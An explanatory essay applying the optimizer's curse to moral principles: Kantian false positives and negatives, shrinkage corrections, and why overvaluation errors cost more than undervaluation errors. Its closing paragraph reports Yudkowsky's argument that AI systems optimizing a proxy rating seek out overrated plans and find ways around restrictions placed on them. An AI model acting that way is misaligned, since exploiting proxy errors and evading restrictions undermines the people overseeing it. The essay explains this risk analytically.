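# The Optimizer's Curse and Moral Principles: Why Choosing the Best-Rated Option Selects Overvaluation Errors

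## In what two ways can a moral principle misjudge a case?

A moral principle is a general statement about which acts are right or wrong, or which outcomes are better or worse. "Keep your promises" is one, and so is the utilitarian rule that people should bring about as much happiness as they can. Philosophers test such principles largely by looking for counterexamples, which are cases where the principle gives the wrong answer. A principle can wrongly imply that something bad is acceptable or that something innocent is wrong. The direction of the error matters when someone uses the principle to choose, because an option picked for its high estimated value tends to be worth less than the estimate. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

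### Ratings and true values

Suppose a principle assigns a numerical rating, U, to every option open to an agent, and each option has a true value, V, on the same scale. The rating error is the difference U − V. If it is positive, the principle overrates the option, which is an overvaluation error, and if it is negative, the error is an undervaluation error. A counterexample is any case in which the principle's rating or verdict is mistaken, in either direction.

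Many principles supply no numbers. "Do not lie," for example, only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. That verdict is still a rating with two values, say 1 for permitted and 0 for forbidden. If the act's real moral status is coded the same way, four combinations of verdict and status are possible.

| | The act is permissible (V = 1) | The act is wrong (V = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| The principle permits it (U = 1) | Correct | Overvaluation error (+1) |
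| The principle forbids it (U = 0) | Undervaluation error (−1) | Correct |

A coarse rating can hide an error that a finer one would reveal. If a principle permits every act rated above zero, and an act with a true value of 2 is rated 9, the verdict "permitted" is correct even though the rating is 7 points too high. The error does no harm until someone prefers this act to other permitted acts because of its rating.

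The meaning of V depends on one's view of morality. Moral realists hold that some moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks, so for them V is the value the option really has. Anti-realists deny this, but they can still speak of error by taking V to be the value we would give the option after full reflection, once we knew the relevant facts and had resolved the inconsistencies in our judgments. People who are not sceptics about morality can use this second reading too. Forschler, in *From Supervenience to “Universal Law”*, counts Immanuel Kant among those who derive moral facts from willing or judgment rather than from detecting something outside us. V is of no use only to someone who thinks his present moral opinions are correct simply because he holds them.

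### A principle that counts only pleasure and pain

One simple form of utilitarianism rates an outcome only by its total pleasure minus its total pain. Suppose this omits two things that are also valuable in themselves, knowledge and autonomy (the ability to run one's own life). Let P be the change in pleasure minus pain that an option would cause, and K the value of the change in knowledge and autonomy. Then the principle's rating is U = P and the true value is V = P + K, so the error is U − V = −K.

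Suppose a government could sedate its whole population into lasting bliss, with machines to feed and wash everyone. With invented figures, let P be +60 and K be −100. The principle rates the plan at +60 when its true value is −40, so it overvalues the plan by 100 points. Now suppose a man could learn from old letters that his admired father had informed on the neighbours. The truth would hurt him, so P is −10, but it is worth knowing, so K is +15. The principle rates the discovery at −10 when its true value is +5, so it undervalues the discovery by 15 points. Someone who did only what the principle rated above zero would sedate the population and keep the man from reading the letters.

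Both mistakes come from the same omission, so knowing what a principle leaves out is not enough to predict which way it will misjudge an option. The direction also depends on whether the option destroys the missing good or adds to it.

Hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, deny that either case is an error. In their view, K is always zero and U equals V. They can explain the common reaction to the sedated population as a habit: people prize knowledge and freedom because these usually lead to pleasure, and they keep prizing them in an imaginary case where that link is gone. Their opponents answer that people react the same way even if we assume the bliss will never fail. A reader who sides with the hedonists can substitute another principle that they reject, because the algebra works for any principle that omits or miscounts something of value.

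### False negatives and false positives in Kant's ethics

Philosophers who write about Kant already sort counterexamples by the direction of the error. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant proposed that a person should act only on a maxim that they could also will to be a law for everybody. Scholars call this the Formula of Universal Law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on. The computer scientist Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, gives its basic form as "I will do" a certain action "for" a certain purpose.

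In Kant's best-known example, a man who needs money considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. To test his maxim, he imagines that everyone who needs money does the same. Lenders would then stop believing such promises. He would be willing a world in which his own false promise could not work, so the maxim fails and the act is wrong.

Scholars disagree about what goes wrong in the imagined world. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, distinguishes several readings. On the logical reading, if everyone adopted the action, it would be inconceivable, because promising would no longer exist. Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which the action would become useless for the agent's purpose.

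Commentators treat the Formula like a medical test, with "positive" meaning that the maxim passes. A false negative is an innocent maxim that fails, which is an undervaluation error. McCarty (2015), in *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative*, gives the example of withdrawing all one's savings on April 15th. Banks do not keep everyone's deposits in cash, so if all savers did this, most could not get their money. Yet a person who empties an account on that date does nothing wrong. Other stock examples are playing tennis at ten on Sunday because the courts are empty then, and buying clockwork trains but never selling any. If everyone played at ten, the courts would be full, and if nobody sold trains, nobody could buy one.

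A false positive is a wrongful maxim that passes the test, which is an overvaluation error. The blog post *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *On What Matters*. A thief takes a wallet from a woman in white who is eating strawberries and reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*, and his maxim is to steal in exactly those circumstances. He can will that everyone adopt it because hardly anyone will ever be able to act on it. Parfit calls this the rarity objection. Names and dates can also make a maxim this narrow. In another example from the literature, a borrower's maxim is to make a lying promise on Tuesday, August 21, to a person called Hildreth Milton Flitcraft.

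Some false positives need no such detail. Korsgaard considers the maxim of killing children who cry at night more than average, to get enough sleep. This maxim passes on the logical reading because killing depends only on the laws of nature and remains conceivable however many people do it. Promising, by contrast, is a social practice that would die out if everyone abused it. The practical reading does better with some acts of violence. Olson gives the example of a job candidate who murders a rival to hold the job securely. If every candidate did this, someone would murder her too, so she would not be secure. But as Forschler points out, Korsgaard concedes that the practical reading has trouble with bad maxims whose purpose could still be achieved if everyone adopted them. Forschler blames the design of the test, which is limited to a world where everyone complies. Some wrongful maxims cause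 conflict only in a world where some people follow them and others do not.

### The Kantian replies

Most defenders of the Formula answer that the troublesome examples misstate the maxim. *Formulating Maxims* proposes a rule that maxims should leave out specifics such as names, dates and times. This rule addresses errors in both directions. Without its date, the saver's maxim becomes something like "withdraw my money when I want it", and a bank can survive everyone acting on that. The borrower's maxim fails because it becomes the ordinary lying promise once Flitcraft and August 21 are removed.

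Olson builds a related step into a formal logic meant for AI agents. This step replaces the names in a maxim with variables, so "Karli makes Jan a false promise to get money for travel" becomes "everyone who wants money for travel makes someone a false promise". The generalized maxim leads to a contradiction when combined with a few background facts, such as that people believe promises to repay only where others keep them.

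Korsgaard adds that a maxim must state the person's reason, because the Formula tests whether that reason is sufficient. In an example she takes from the literature, a woman resolves to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds. This is not a proper maxim, because a low birth weight is not recognizable as a reason for killing. The examples of the white dress and the strawberries also seem to be excluded on this ground. The requirement does not remove every false positive, as Korsgaard acknowledges. The maxim about crying children is her own repaired version, which includes a reason and is still a false positive.

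A different answer to the Flitcraft case accepts the narrow maxim and argues that it fails anyway. If the maxim were a universal law, everyone would act on it and everyone, including Flitcraft, would know it, so he would refuse to hand over any money on August 21. This argument works for deception, where the victim has to be fooled, but it is less clear that it helps with Parfit's thief, who needs only a woman absorbed in her book.

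Other Kantians doubt that anyone has such narrow maxims. In their view, a maxim is a general policy of life, like Kant's example of letting no insult go unavenged, and a plan for one Tuesday is only an intention. Kahn notes in *Individual maxim tokens not abstract maxim types* that how general a principle must be to count as a maxim is still in dispute. Kant's own account of temptation counts somewhat against the doubters, because it describes people acting on what is effectively a narrow maxim. He observes that people who break a duty usually want the rule to stand for everyone else while they make an exception for themselves, perhaps "only for this once".

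Parfit's remedy is to describe the act by its morally relevant features rather than in the agent's words. Under that description, the thief steals from someone no richer than himself for his own amusement, and he could not rationally will that everyone do that. *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* objects that something has to determine which features are relevant, and if an earlier moral theory does so, the Formula is no longer the fundamental principle. A reader replies in a comment on the post that Kantians may take some notion of moral relevance as basic and need not be embarrassed by it. Olson's more technical approach faces the same difficulty. A murderer could truthfully describe the killing as destroying a collection of cells, and the maxim might pass under that description. The logic takes a well-worded maxim as given, and Olson accepts that producing one probably still requires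 moral judgment.

Fixing one kind of error can also introduce the other. A saver can make an innocent maxim pass by adding a qualification, such as "provided that the bank can pay its other customers", but a thief could add qualifications too. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), another formal version of Kant's test, includes the circumstances of the act in the maxim and acknowledges that this invites the "tailoring objection", the complaint that people can specify maxims arbitrarily until they pass. Olson leaves circumstances out for that reason, and so ignores context that sometimes matters. McCarty disputes that this trade-off is unavoidable. He sorts the familiar false negatives into three groups with a remedy for each, and argues that his ways of rewording failed maxims, including added conditional clauses, create no false positives elsewhere. If he is right, Kantians can remove the false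 negatives without this side effect, but they would still have to deal with the false positives that were already there.

### Who goes looking for which error

An act has many true descriptions, and the person about to perform it usually picks the one to test. In *A New Kantian Response to Maxim-Fiddling*, Sneddon (2011) addresses the old suspicion that one can defeat Kant's test by designing, for any action, a maxim that is sure to pass. Sneddon finds the existing replies unsatisfactory and looks for a better one in the Formula of Universal Law together with Kant's second formula, which requires us to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means.

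Kant describes this motive as a natural tendency to quibble with the strict laws of duty and, where possible, to make them "better suited to our wishes and inclinations". Sticker (2021), in *Rationalizing (Vernünfteln)*, a study of this part of Kant's thought, stresses that reason is the source of morality but also lets people seem to justify their transgressions to themselves.

Such a person wants to do something and would like the Formula to permit it, so he tries one wording of his maxim after another and stops at the first that passes. He discards any wording that fails, whether or not the test was right to fail it, and he has no motive to reword a passing maxim until it fails. If the act is wrong, he therefore either gives up or finds a false positive. If the act is innocent, a false negative delays him only until he removes a detail such as "on April 15th". A prosecutor or a jealous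 rival who wanted to condemn the same act would instead reword the maxim until it failed.

### Why logic treats the two errors alike

None of this makes a false positive better evidence against the Formula than a false negative. Olson states the principle with "if and only if": acting on a maxim is permissible if and only if the maxim passes the test. That statement joins two claims, each about all maxims:

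- If a maxim passes, acting on it is permissible.
- If acting on a maxim is permissible, it passes.

The principle claims that every maxim that passes its test is permissible and that every permissible maxim passes. A single wrongful maxim that passes refutes the first claim, and a single innocent maxim that fails refutes the second, so either is enough to show that the principle is false. A defender can avoid one kind of counterexample only by weakening the principle. The rule in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, for example, prohibits well-formed maxims that people cannot universalize, but does not add that all others are permissible. Parfit's thief is therefore no counterexample to that rule, but the rule also cannot establish that any action is permissible.

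The same holds for principles that assign numbers. The claim that U equals V for every option is false if the two differ for any option, in either direction. The sedated population and the father's letters count equally against the claim that only pleasure and pain matter, even though one error is 100 points and the other 15. If overvaluation errors do more harm than undervaluation errors, the cause must be how people use the principle, specifically which options they search through and what they do with the top-rated one.

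## Why is the option rated best overrated on average?

The highest-rated option tends to be worth less than its rating, even if the ratings are not too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved and named this result in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who advise companies on choices such as how to develop an oil field, but their reasoning applies to any ratings that contain errors.

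Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as the value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real study might cost $50,000 when a complete one would cost millions, so its estimate will be somewhat off. Similarly, a moral principle gives a quick estimate of a value that a person could otherwise find only by thinking through everything relevant.

### The winner's curse

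Oil engineers noticed a version of the effect decades earlier. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces it to a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell of the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who were struck by how little companies had earned from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. If the rights to a tract are worth the same to every company, but each has to guess how much oil is there, the companies that guess highest tend to bid highest, so the winner has probably guessed too high. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) quotes Capen and his colleagues as saying that a company "tends to win tracts (or prizes) which it has overvalued" and to lose those it has undervalued, and its mathematical model of auctions supports them.

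The effect also occurs without rival bidders. As Thaler recounts, Brown showed in 1974 that a firm that considers many investment projects and funds only a few will tend to earn less than it projected, even if its projections are right on average for the whole set. In 1984 Harrison and March described the same pattern, which they called postdecision surprise, in any decision with great uncertainty or many alternatives. As in an auction, the highest estimate determines the outcome, but the estimates come from one person assessing many options instead of many bidders assessing one item.

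### The proof

The proof assumes that the ratings are unbiased, meaning that if we hold an option's true value fixed, its rating averaged over possible errors equals that value. Let *b* be the option with the highest true value and *c* the option with the highest rating. (If several options tie for the highest true value, *b* is one of them, picked before anyone sees the ratings.) The optimizer chooses *c* and does not know which option is *b*.

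1. Since *b* is the best option, V(b) is at least as high as V(c). Therefore U(c) − V(c) ≥ U(c) − V(b).
2. Since *c* has the highest rating, U(c) is at least as high as U(b). Therefore U(c) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b).
3. Putting these together, U(c) − V(c) ≥ U(b) − V(b). The rating error of the chosen option is at least as large as the rating error of the best option.
4. The true values alone determine which option is *b*, so its average error is zero. The average error of the chosen option is therefore zero or more.

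*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that goes through this proof, adds that the average is exactly zero only if *c* and *b* are certain to be the same option. If there is any chance that errors will change the choice, the optimizer should expect a shortfall.

Every option's rating can be unbiased while the chosen option's rating is biased upward, because the two averages cover different occasions. An option's errors cancel out over all the occasions on which someone rates it. Over only the occasions on which it comes first, they average above zero, because overrating an option makes it more likely to come first.

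A general tendency to rate things too low would cancel the curse only if it were strong. Thaler describes 48 auctions in which Bazerman and Samuelson sold business students jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students guessed $5.13 on average, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the average winner lost about $2.

### How large the shortfall is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, a person chooses the highest-rated of three options that are all worth exactly zero. The ratings are independent and unbiased, and their errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of ratings fall within one point of the truth. The highest rating is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The other seven times, the person chooses an overrated option. The highest rating averages 0.85, all of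 which is error because the option is worth zero. This error is proportional to the standard deviation, so if the standard deviation were 20 points, the chosen option would be overrated by about 17 points on average.

The shortfall grows with the number of options. The figures for up to ten options come from Smith and Winkler, and the figure for 30 comes from a textbook by Russell and Norvig, which Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

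| Options compared, all of equal true value | Expected shortfall, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the growth in overrating with the number of options from the chance that every rating stays low. If one rating has probability F of falling below some level, then *n* independent ratings all fall below it with probability F to the power *n*. A single rating has an 84% chance of being less than one standard deviation too high, so the chance that this holds for all ten ratings is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18%. With ten equally good options, the chosen one is therefore overrated by more than one standard deviation about 82% of the time. The growth slows as options are added, because each new option is less likely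 to beat the current leader. On average, the chosen option falls short of its rating by about 3.2 standard deviations with a thousand options and 4.9 with a million.

Options of equal value are an extreme case, because their ratings differ only through error. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with errors of standard deviation 1. As the gap Δ widens, errors are less likely to put the wrong option first, and the shortfall shrinks. The 2006 paper's figures for this case were incorrect because of a mistake in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler replaced them with much larger ones in a correction dated February 2007.

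| Gap between neighbouring true values (Δ) | Expected shortfall (corrected) | Figure printed in 2006 | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

If the options differ in value by as much as the typical error, the curse shrinks by little more than a third on the corrected figures, compared with about three quarters on the printed ones. The curse is therefore a concern even when the options differ noticeably in value.

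How much the chosen option is overrated also depends on whether the errors are independent. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, all based on the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but the ranking may still be right. They also consider two equally good options, each equally likely to be rated too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one rating is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option is usually overrated. If the errors always match, both ratings are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the chosen option is not overrated on average.

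A moral principle that counts only pleasure and pain would overrate all of a government's plans equally if each plan reduced citizens' knowledge and autonomy by the same amount. It would still rank the plans correctly. The omission affects the choice only when some plans reduce knowledge and autonomy more than others.

### Why unreliable ratings come out on top

The explanation so far assumes that all ratings are equally reliable. If some are less reliable than others, the options with the least reliable ratings are the most likely to be rated very high. They are just as likely to be rated very low, but the optimizer doesn't choose them when that happens.

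A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labelled 50, and the label is accurate. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each is labelled 45 plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, which gives 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. A person who takes the box labelled 60 gets 45 coins, 15 fewer than expected and 5 fewer than the first box holds.

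In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal (2026) simulated the same problem for a donor choosing among 30 charities. The charities' true effects, in lives saved per million dollars, had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for half the charities, which titotal calls grounded, and 200 for the speculative half. The two groups were equally good on average, but a speculative charity had the highest estimate in 93% of ten thousand runs. A donor who chose the best-rated grounded charity saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the charity with the highest estimate overall.

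A moral principle's ratings probably vary in reliability too. People have long judged acts such as repaying a loan or breaking a promise, so they have had many chances to notice when a principle's ratings of them are wrong. They have no such experience with sedating a whole population. If the principle's errors are larger in unfamiliar cases, those cases will be overrepresented among its top ratings.

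### Correcting the ratings

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each rating before comparing the options. The adjustment combines the rating with a prior, which is a view of how valuable such options tend to be, formed before rating them. If both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, the formula is simple. Let *m* be the average true value of options of this kind. Then:

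adjusted value = m + α × (U − m), where α = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of errors / standard deviation of true values)²)

The factor α lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the errors are small compared with the real differences between options, and close to 0 when the errors are comparatively large. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage because it pulls every rating towards the average.

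Suppose options of a certain kind have an average true value of 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and we use a principle to rate two of them. Option A is rated 20, and the errors in rating options like A have a standard deviation of 20. Option B is rated 12, and the errors for options like B have a standard deviation of 5.

| Option | Rating (U) | Standard deviation of errors | α | Adjusted value |
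|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 | 4 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 9.6 |

The adjustment reverses the ranking. If the two ratings had been equally reliable, the adjustment would have multiplied both by the same factor and left A ahead.

The correction works because the adjusted value is the average true value of all options with the same rating and reliability. An unbiased rating is right on average among options with the same true value, but the optimizer knows only the rating and needs to know how good options with that rating tend to be. Options with a true value of 20 are rare here, since 20 is two standard deviations above the average. Most options rated 20 are therefore ordinary ones that the principle has overrated, and few are excellent ones that it has underrated. Someone who chooses by adjusted values will still be wrong about particular options,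 but those errors will average out to zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that this person's choices are also at least as good, on average, as those of someone who follows the raw ratings.

In titotal's simulation, the correction multiplied the estimates for grounded charities by 0.8 and those for speculative charities by 0.2. The donor then chose a grounded charity 90% of the time. The donor also picked the better of the top grounded charity and the top speculative one 75% of the time, up from about 30% before the correction.

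### What the correction cannot fix

The simulated donor knew exactly how much the charities varied and how large the errors were. Nobody knows this about real charities, because an evaluator sees only estimates, which mix real differences with errors. As titotal notes, the evaluator would also have to know how correlated the errors are and whether extreme values are more common than a normal distribution implies. The charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, but it does discount some weak evidence heavily. For example, it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13, largely because the estimate is based on follow-ups to a single experiment.

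It is even harder to say where the prior should come from for moral principles, because it would have to describe how true moral value varies across the available options, and people who disagree about moral principles may disagree about that too. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the guarantee of zero average surprise holds only if the chooser's prior matches the real distribution. Someone who wrongly thinks that extremely good options are common will shrink the ratings too little and still be disappointed on average.

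A wide search makes this problem worse. The adjusted value is itself a rating, and a person who searches for the highest one will tend to find options whose prior or error estimate is wrong in a way that makes them look better than they are. If the errors in option A's rating have a standard deviation of 20 but the chooser believes it is 5, the formula gives A an adjusted value of 16 instead of 4, and A ranks above B. If only one option in a thousand has such a mistake, a person comparing five options will probably never encounter one, but among a million options there will be about a thousand, and these will be heavily overrepresented at the top of the list.

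Ben-Haim suggests a method that doesn't need a prior. It sets a minimum acceptable value and chooses the option that could fall furthest short of its rating, relative to its usual error, and still reach that minimum. If the minimum is 5, option A can fall short by (20 − 5) / 20 = 0.75 times its usual error and option B by (12 − 5) / 5 = 1.4 times, so B is again the better choice. The method still needs the right error sizes, so a wide search can make it fail in the same way.

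One can also choose by one set of ratings and predict the result from a second, independent set. The errors that put an option first in one set do not affect its rating in the other, so the prediction is unbiased. In ethics, the second rating might come from someone who does not accept the principle and does not know how the options rate under it. If the first rater is a utilitarian, a second utilitarian would be less useful, because both would leave out the same considerations. Using the second rating only to predict the result makes the expectation more accurate but does not improve the choice.

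### Does the curse apply to a fixed rule?

A moral principle gives the same rating whenever it is applied to the same facts, unlike a measuring instrument, whose readings vary slightly. Someone who twice rates a plan by the pleasure and pain it would cause, for example, gets the same number both times. Statistics about random error can therefore seem irrelevant to ethics.

But the first three steps of the proof do not use probability, so they apply to any list of ratings and true values, whatever produced the errors. If an optimizer chooses a worse option over the best one, the chosen option's error must exceed the best option's error by at least the value lost. Otherwise the worse option could not have been rated highest.

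Only the fourth step involves an average, which can be taken across different cases. We can return to the principle that counts only pleasure and pain, again assuming that knowledge and autonomy matter too. Six possible policies have the following invented values.

| Policy | Change in knowledge and autonomy (K) | Rating (U) | True value (V) | Rating error (U − V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15 | 35 | 20 | +15 |
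| 2 | −15 | 25 | 10 | +15 |
| 3 | −15 | 15 | 0 | +15 |
| 4 | +15 | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| 5 | +15 | −5 | 10 | −15 |
| 6 | +15 | −15 | 0 | −15 |

The principle overrates three policies and underrates three by the same amount, so its average error is zero. Suppose a government has to choose between two of the six. In 12 of the 15 possible pairs, the policy with the higher rating is an overrated one. If every pair is equally likely, the average error of the chosen policy is +9. With three policies to choose from and the same ratings, it rises to +13.5, because the government ends up with an underrated policy only if its options are policies 4, 5 and 6.

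This kind of effect does not require random measurements either. OnlineStatBook's *Regression Toward the Mean* explains that when students take a test twice, those with extreme scores the first time tend to score closer to the average the second time, whenever the correlation between the two tests is less than perfect. In the table, the correlation between ratings and true values is about 0.48. As titotal observes, bad assumptions and arithmetical mistakes produce the curse just as luck does.

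The objection does show, however, that the argument requires a principle that does not systematically underrate the best options. A principle that rated every good option at exactly half its true value would always pick the best one, and the result would always be better than expected. Repeating the calculation and averaging the results reduces random errors but not fixed ones, because a principle that omits autonomy will omit it every time. But fixed errors follow a pattern, so people who notice the pattern can revise the principle.

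### A disappointing choice is not always a bad one

In the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) stresses that the curse is a fault in the estimate and does not show that the decision was bad. Thaler similarly distinguishes between auction winners who lose money because the tract is worth less than their bid and those who make a smaller profit than they expected.

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) study companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one that performs best. They distinguish how much the company overestimates the version it chose from regret, which is how much it loses by not having chosen the version that was truly best. Regret depends only on which version the company picks, not on how well the company expects that version to perform. In their simulations, when the versions really differed, choosing the best performer did well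 on regret, even though the uncorrected estimate of its value was often too high.

Smith and Winkler's examples show how much the expected shortfall can differ from the average regret. When all three options are worth zero, the expected shortfall is at its largest, 0.85, but regret is zero because no other choice would have been better. When the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the highest rating averages about 1.22 and the chosen option is worth about 0.68 on average, so the expected shortfall is 0.54. The best option is worth 1, so the average regret is only 0.32. The incorrect figure of 0.22 in the 2006 paper equals the average highest rating minus the value of the best option, which suggests that the faulty simulation subtracted the best option's value instead of the chosen option's.

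Choosing from more options can increase both the value of the choice and the disappointment. Thaler's example is a university department hiring an assistant professor. If it interviews more candidates, it will probably hire someone better, but that person is also more likely to fall short of expectations. The same happens with the grounded charities in titotal's model. With ten to choose from, the top-rated charity is estimated to save about 172 lives on average and actually saves about 138. With 30, the estimate averages about 228 and the charity saves about 183. The shortfall grows from 34 lives to 46, but the donor saves 45 more lives. In cases like this, where every rating is equally reliable and the errors follow a normal distribution, taking the top-rated option is still the best policy.

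The curse leads to worse choices when some ratings are more reliable than others, as with the boxes of coins. It can also lead an optimizer to do something harmful. If doing nothing has a value of zero, option A, which is rated 20 but has large errors, has about a one in three chance of being worse than doing nothing. For option B, rated 12, the chance is less than one in fifty.

A bad choice can also come without disappointment. Suppose a principle correctly rates one option at 10 and wrongly rates another at 5 when it is worth 20. The optimizer takes the first and gets what was expected, so nothing about the result reveals that the other option was worth 10 points more.

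## Why do wrongly forbidden options usually cost an optimizer little?

When a principle wrongly forbids a good option, an optimizer can usually take another that is nearly as good. But if the optimizer picks a bad option because the principle overrates it, the good options that were available don't reduce the harm. Undervaluation errors therefore tend to do little harm, while overvaluation errors can do a great deal, even when the two are equally large and equally common.

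### The loss inequality

Let a* be the option with the highest true value, and let â be the option with the highest rating, which the optimizer takes. (In the proof of the optimizer's curse, these were *b* and *c*.) The optimizer's loss, or regret, is V(a*) − V(â). Adding and subtracting the two ratings splits it into three parts:

V(a*) − V(â) = [V(a*) − U(a*)] + [U(a*) − U(â)] + [U(â) − V(â)]

The middle bracket is zero or negative because no option has a higher rating than â. Dropping it gives the inequality:

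V(a*) − V(â) ≤ [V(a*) − U(a*)] + [U(â) − V(â)]

The first remaining bracket is the amount by which the principle underrates the best option, and the other is the amount by which it overrates the chosen option. Underrating therefore matters only for the best option, and if the principle rates that one correctly, it can underrate a thousand others without causing any loss. Overrating matters for whichever option is chosen, which might be any of them if the principle overrates it enough.

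The same split is standard in statistics. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the theory behind neural networks, applies it to choosing the prediction rule with the smallest errors on a sample of data. As in the proof of the optimizer's curse, the error averages to zero at the truly best rule but not at the chosen one. If a principle's ratings are unbiased, the average loss therefore cannot exceed the average overrating of the chosen option.

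In the inequality, an error of 300 points in either bracket allows a loss of up to 300, but accurately rated alternatives can limit the loss from undervaluation. If a principle underrates some options but overrates none, the chosen option â is at least as good as any option *x* that the principle rates accurately, because V(â) ≥ U(â) ≥ U(x) = V(x). The loss is therefore no larger than the gap in value between the best option and the best accurately rated alternative, however badly the principle underrates the best option. Overvaluation has no such cap, because a bad option can be rated above every good alternative.

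Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, combine these points in a theorem about anyone who optimizes a stand-in for a real goal. In terms of ratings and true values, it is:

loss ≤ the minimum over all *x* of ([V(a*) − V(x)] + [V(x) − U(x)]) + the maximum over all *x* of [U(x) − V(x)]

The minimum is small if there is even one good option that the principle does not seriously underrate. The maximum is small only if the principle seriously overrates no option at all. Nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions, because some cases reach it exactly. Suppose one option is worth 0, another is worth 1, and the principle rates both at 1. An optimizer who breaks the tie by taking the worthless option loses 1, which is all that the bound allows. (The paper's appendix breaks the tie the other way, apparently by mistake,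 which would make the loss zero.)

### Equal errors with unequal costs

Suppose options A, B and C are worth 100, 98 and −190. A principle rates two of them correctly and misrates the third by 300 points. This can happen in six ways.

| The single error | Ratings of A, B and C | Option chosen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A underrated | −200, 98, −190 | B | 2 |
| B underrated | 100, −202, −190 | A | 0 |
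| C underrated | 100, 98, −490 | A | 0 |
| A overrated | 400, 98, −190 | A | 0 |
| B overrated | 100, 398, −190 | B | 2 |
| C overrated | 100, 98, 110 | C | 290 |

If all six errors are equally likely, the optimizer loses about 0.7 points on average from an undervaluation error and about 97 from an overvaluation error. Underrating A by three million points instead of 300 would still lose it only 2 points, because it would still choose B.

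The pattern holds for any list of options on which the principle makes a single error. An undervaluation error changes the choice only if it ranks the best option below the runner-up, and the optimizer then takes the runner-up. An overvaluation error changes the choice by putting another option first, and that option is at best the runner-up. The optimizer therefore loses at least as much value as it would from an undervaluation error that changes the choice, and possibly far more. But the loss cannot exceed the size of the overvaluation error, so C would not have won if the principle had overrated it by less than 290 points.

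The principle that counts only pleasure and pain can produce the same numbers. Suppose a government has three possible policies, again with invented figures. It could open the files of the former secret police, which would cause much pain but tell people the truth about their lives. It could build clinics, or it could sedate the whole population.

| Policy | Pleasure minus pain (P), which is the rating U | Change in knowledge and autonomy (K) | True value (V) |
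|---|---|---|---|
| Open the files | −200 | +300 | 100 |
| Build clinics | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Sedate everyone | 110 | −300 | −190 |

If the government cannot sedate everyone, it builds clinics and loses 2 points by keeping the files closed. If it can, it sedates everyone and loses 290. In that case, correcting the rating of the files to 100 would not help, because sedation would still have the highest rating, 110. Correcting only the rating of sedation would reduce the loss to 2.

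Rules that merely permit or forbid work in a similar way. A person first discards the forbidden acts and then chooses among the rest by preference. A mistaken prohibition removes one act, so the person loses the difference in value between that act and the best one left. If Kant's test wrongly forbids playing tennis at ten on Sunday, the player can go at a busier time and wait for a court. A mistaken permission makes a wrong act available. If the test permits killing children who cry at night, a parent who wants sleep above all will kill the child. Mistaken prohibitions do more harm when the forbidden act has no close substitute.

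### Errors that all options share

An error that every option shares does not change the ranking, as with the government plans that all reduce autonomy equally. In the inequality, adding 50 points to every rating lowers the first bracket by 50 and raises the second by 50. But the error must apply to every option, including doing nothing. A principle that overrates every new policy by 50 points but rates the status quo correctly can lead a government to adopt a policy that is worse than no change.

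Counting overrated options is also a poor way to predict the loss. Underrating A by 300 points leads to the same choice as rating A correctly and overrating B and C by 300 each. The second case has two overvaluation errors and no undervaluation error, but the loss is still 2 because B and C keep their order. An overvaluation error causes a large loss when it lifts a bad option above good ones.

### Why a search finds overrated options without looking for them

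Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, argues that an agent that neutrally optimizes U will in effect seek out places where U exceeds V. "Neutrally" means that the agent aims only for a high rating and has no preference for errors. *Goodness estimate biaser* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses AI systems that find ways around the restrictions placed on them. Yudkowsky calls this selection "pseudo-adversarial" because it can produce the plans an enemy would choose, although the system has no goal of thwarting anyone.

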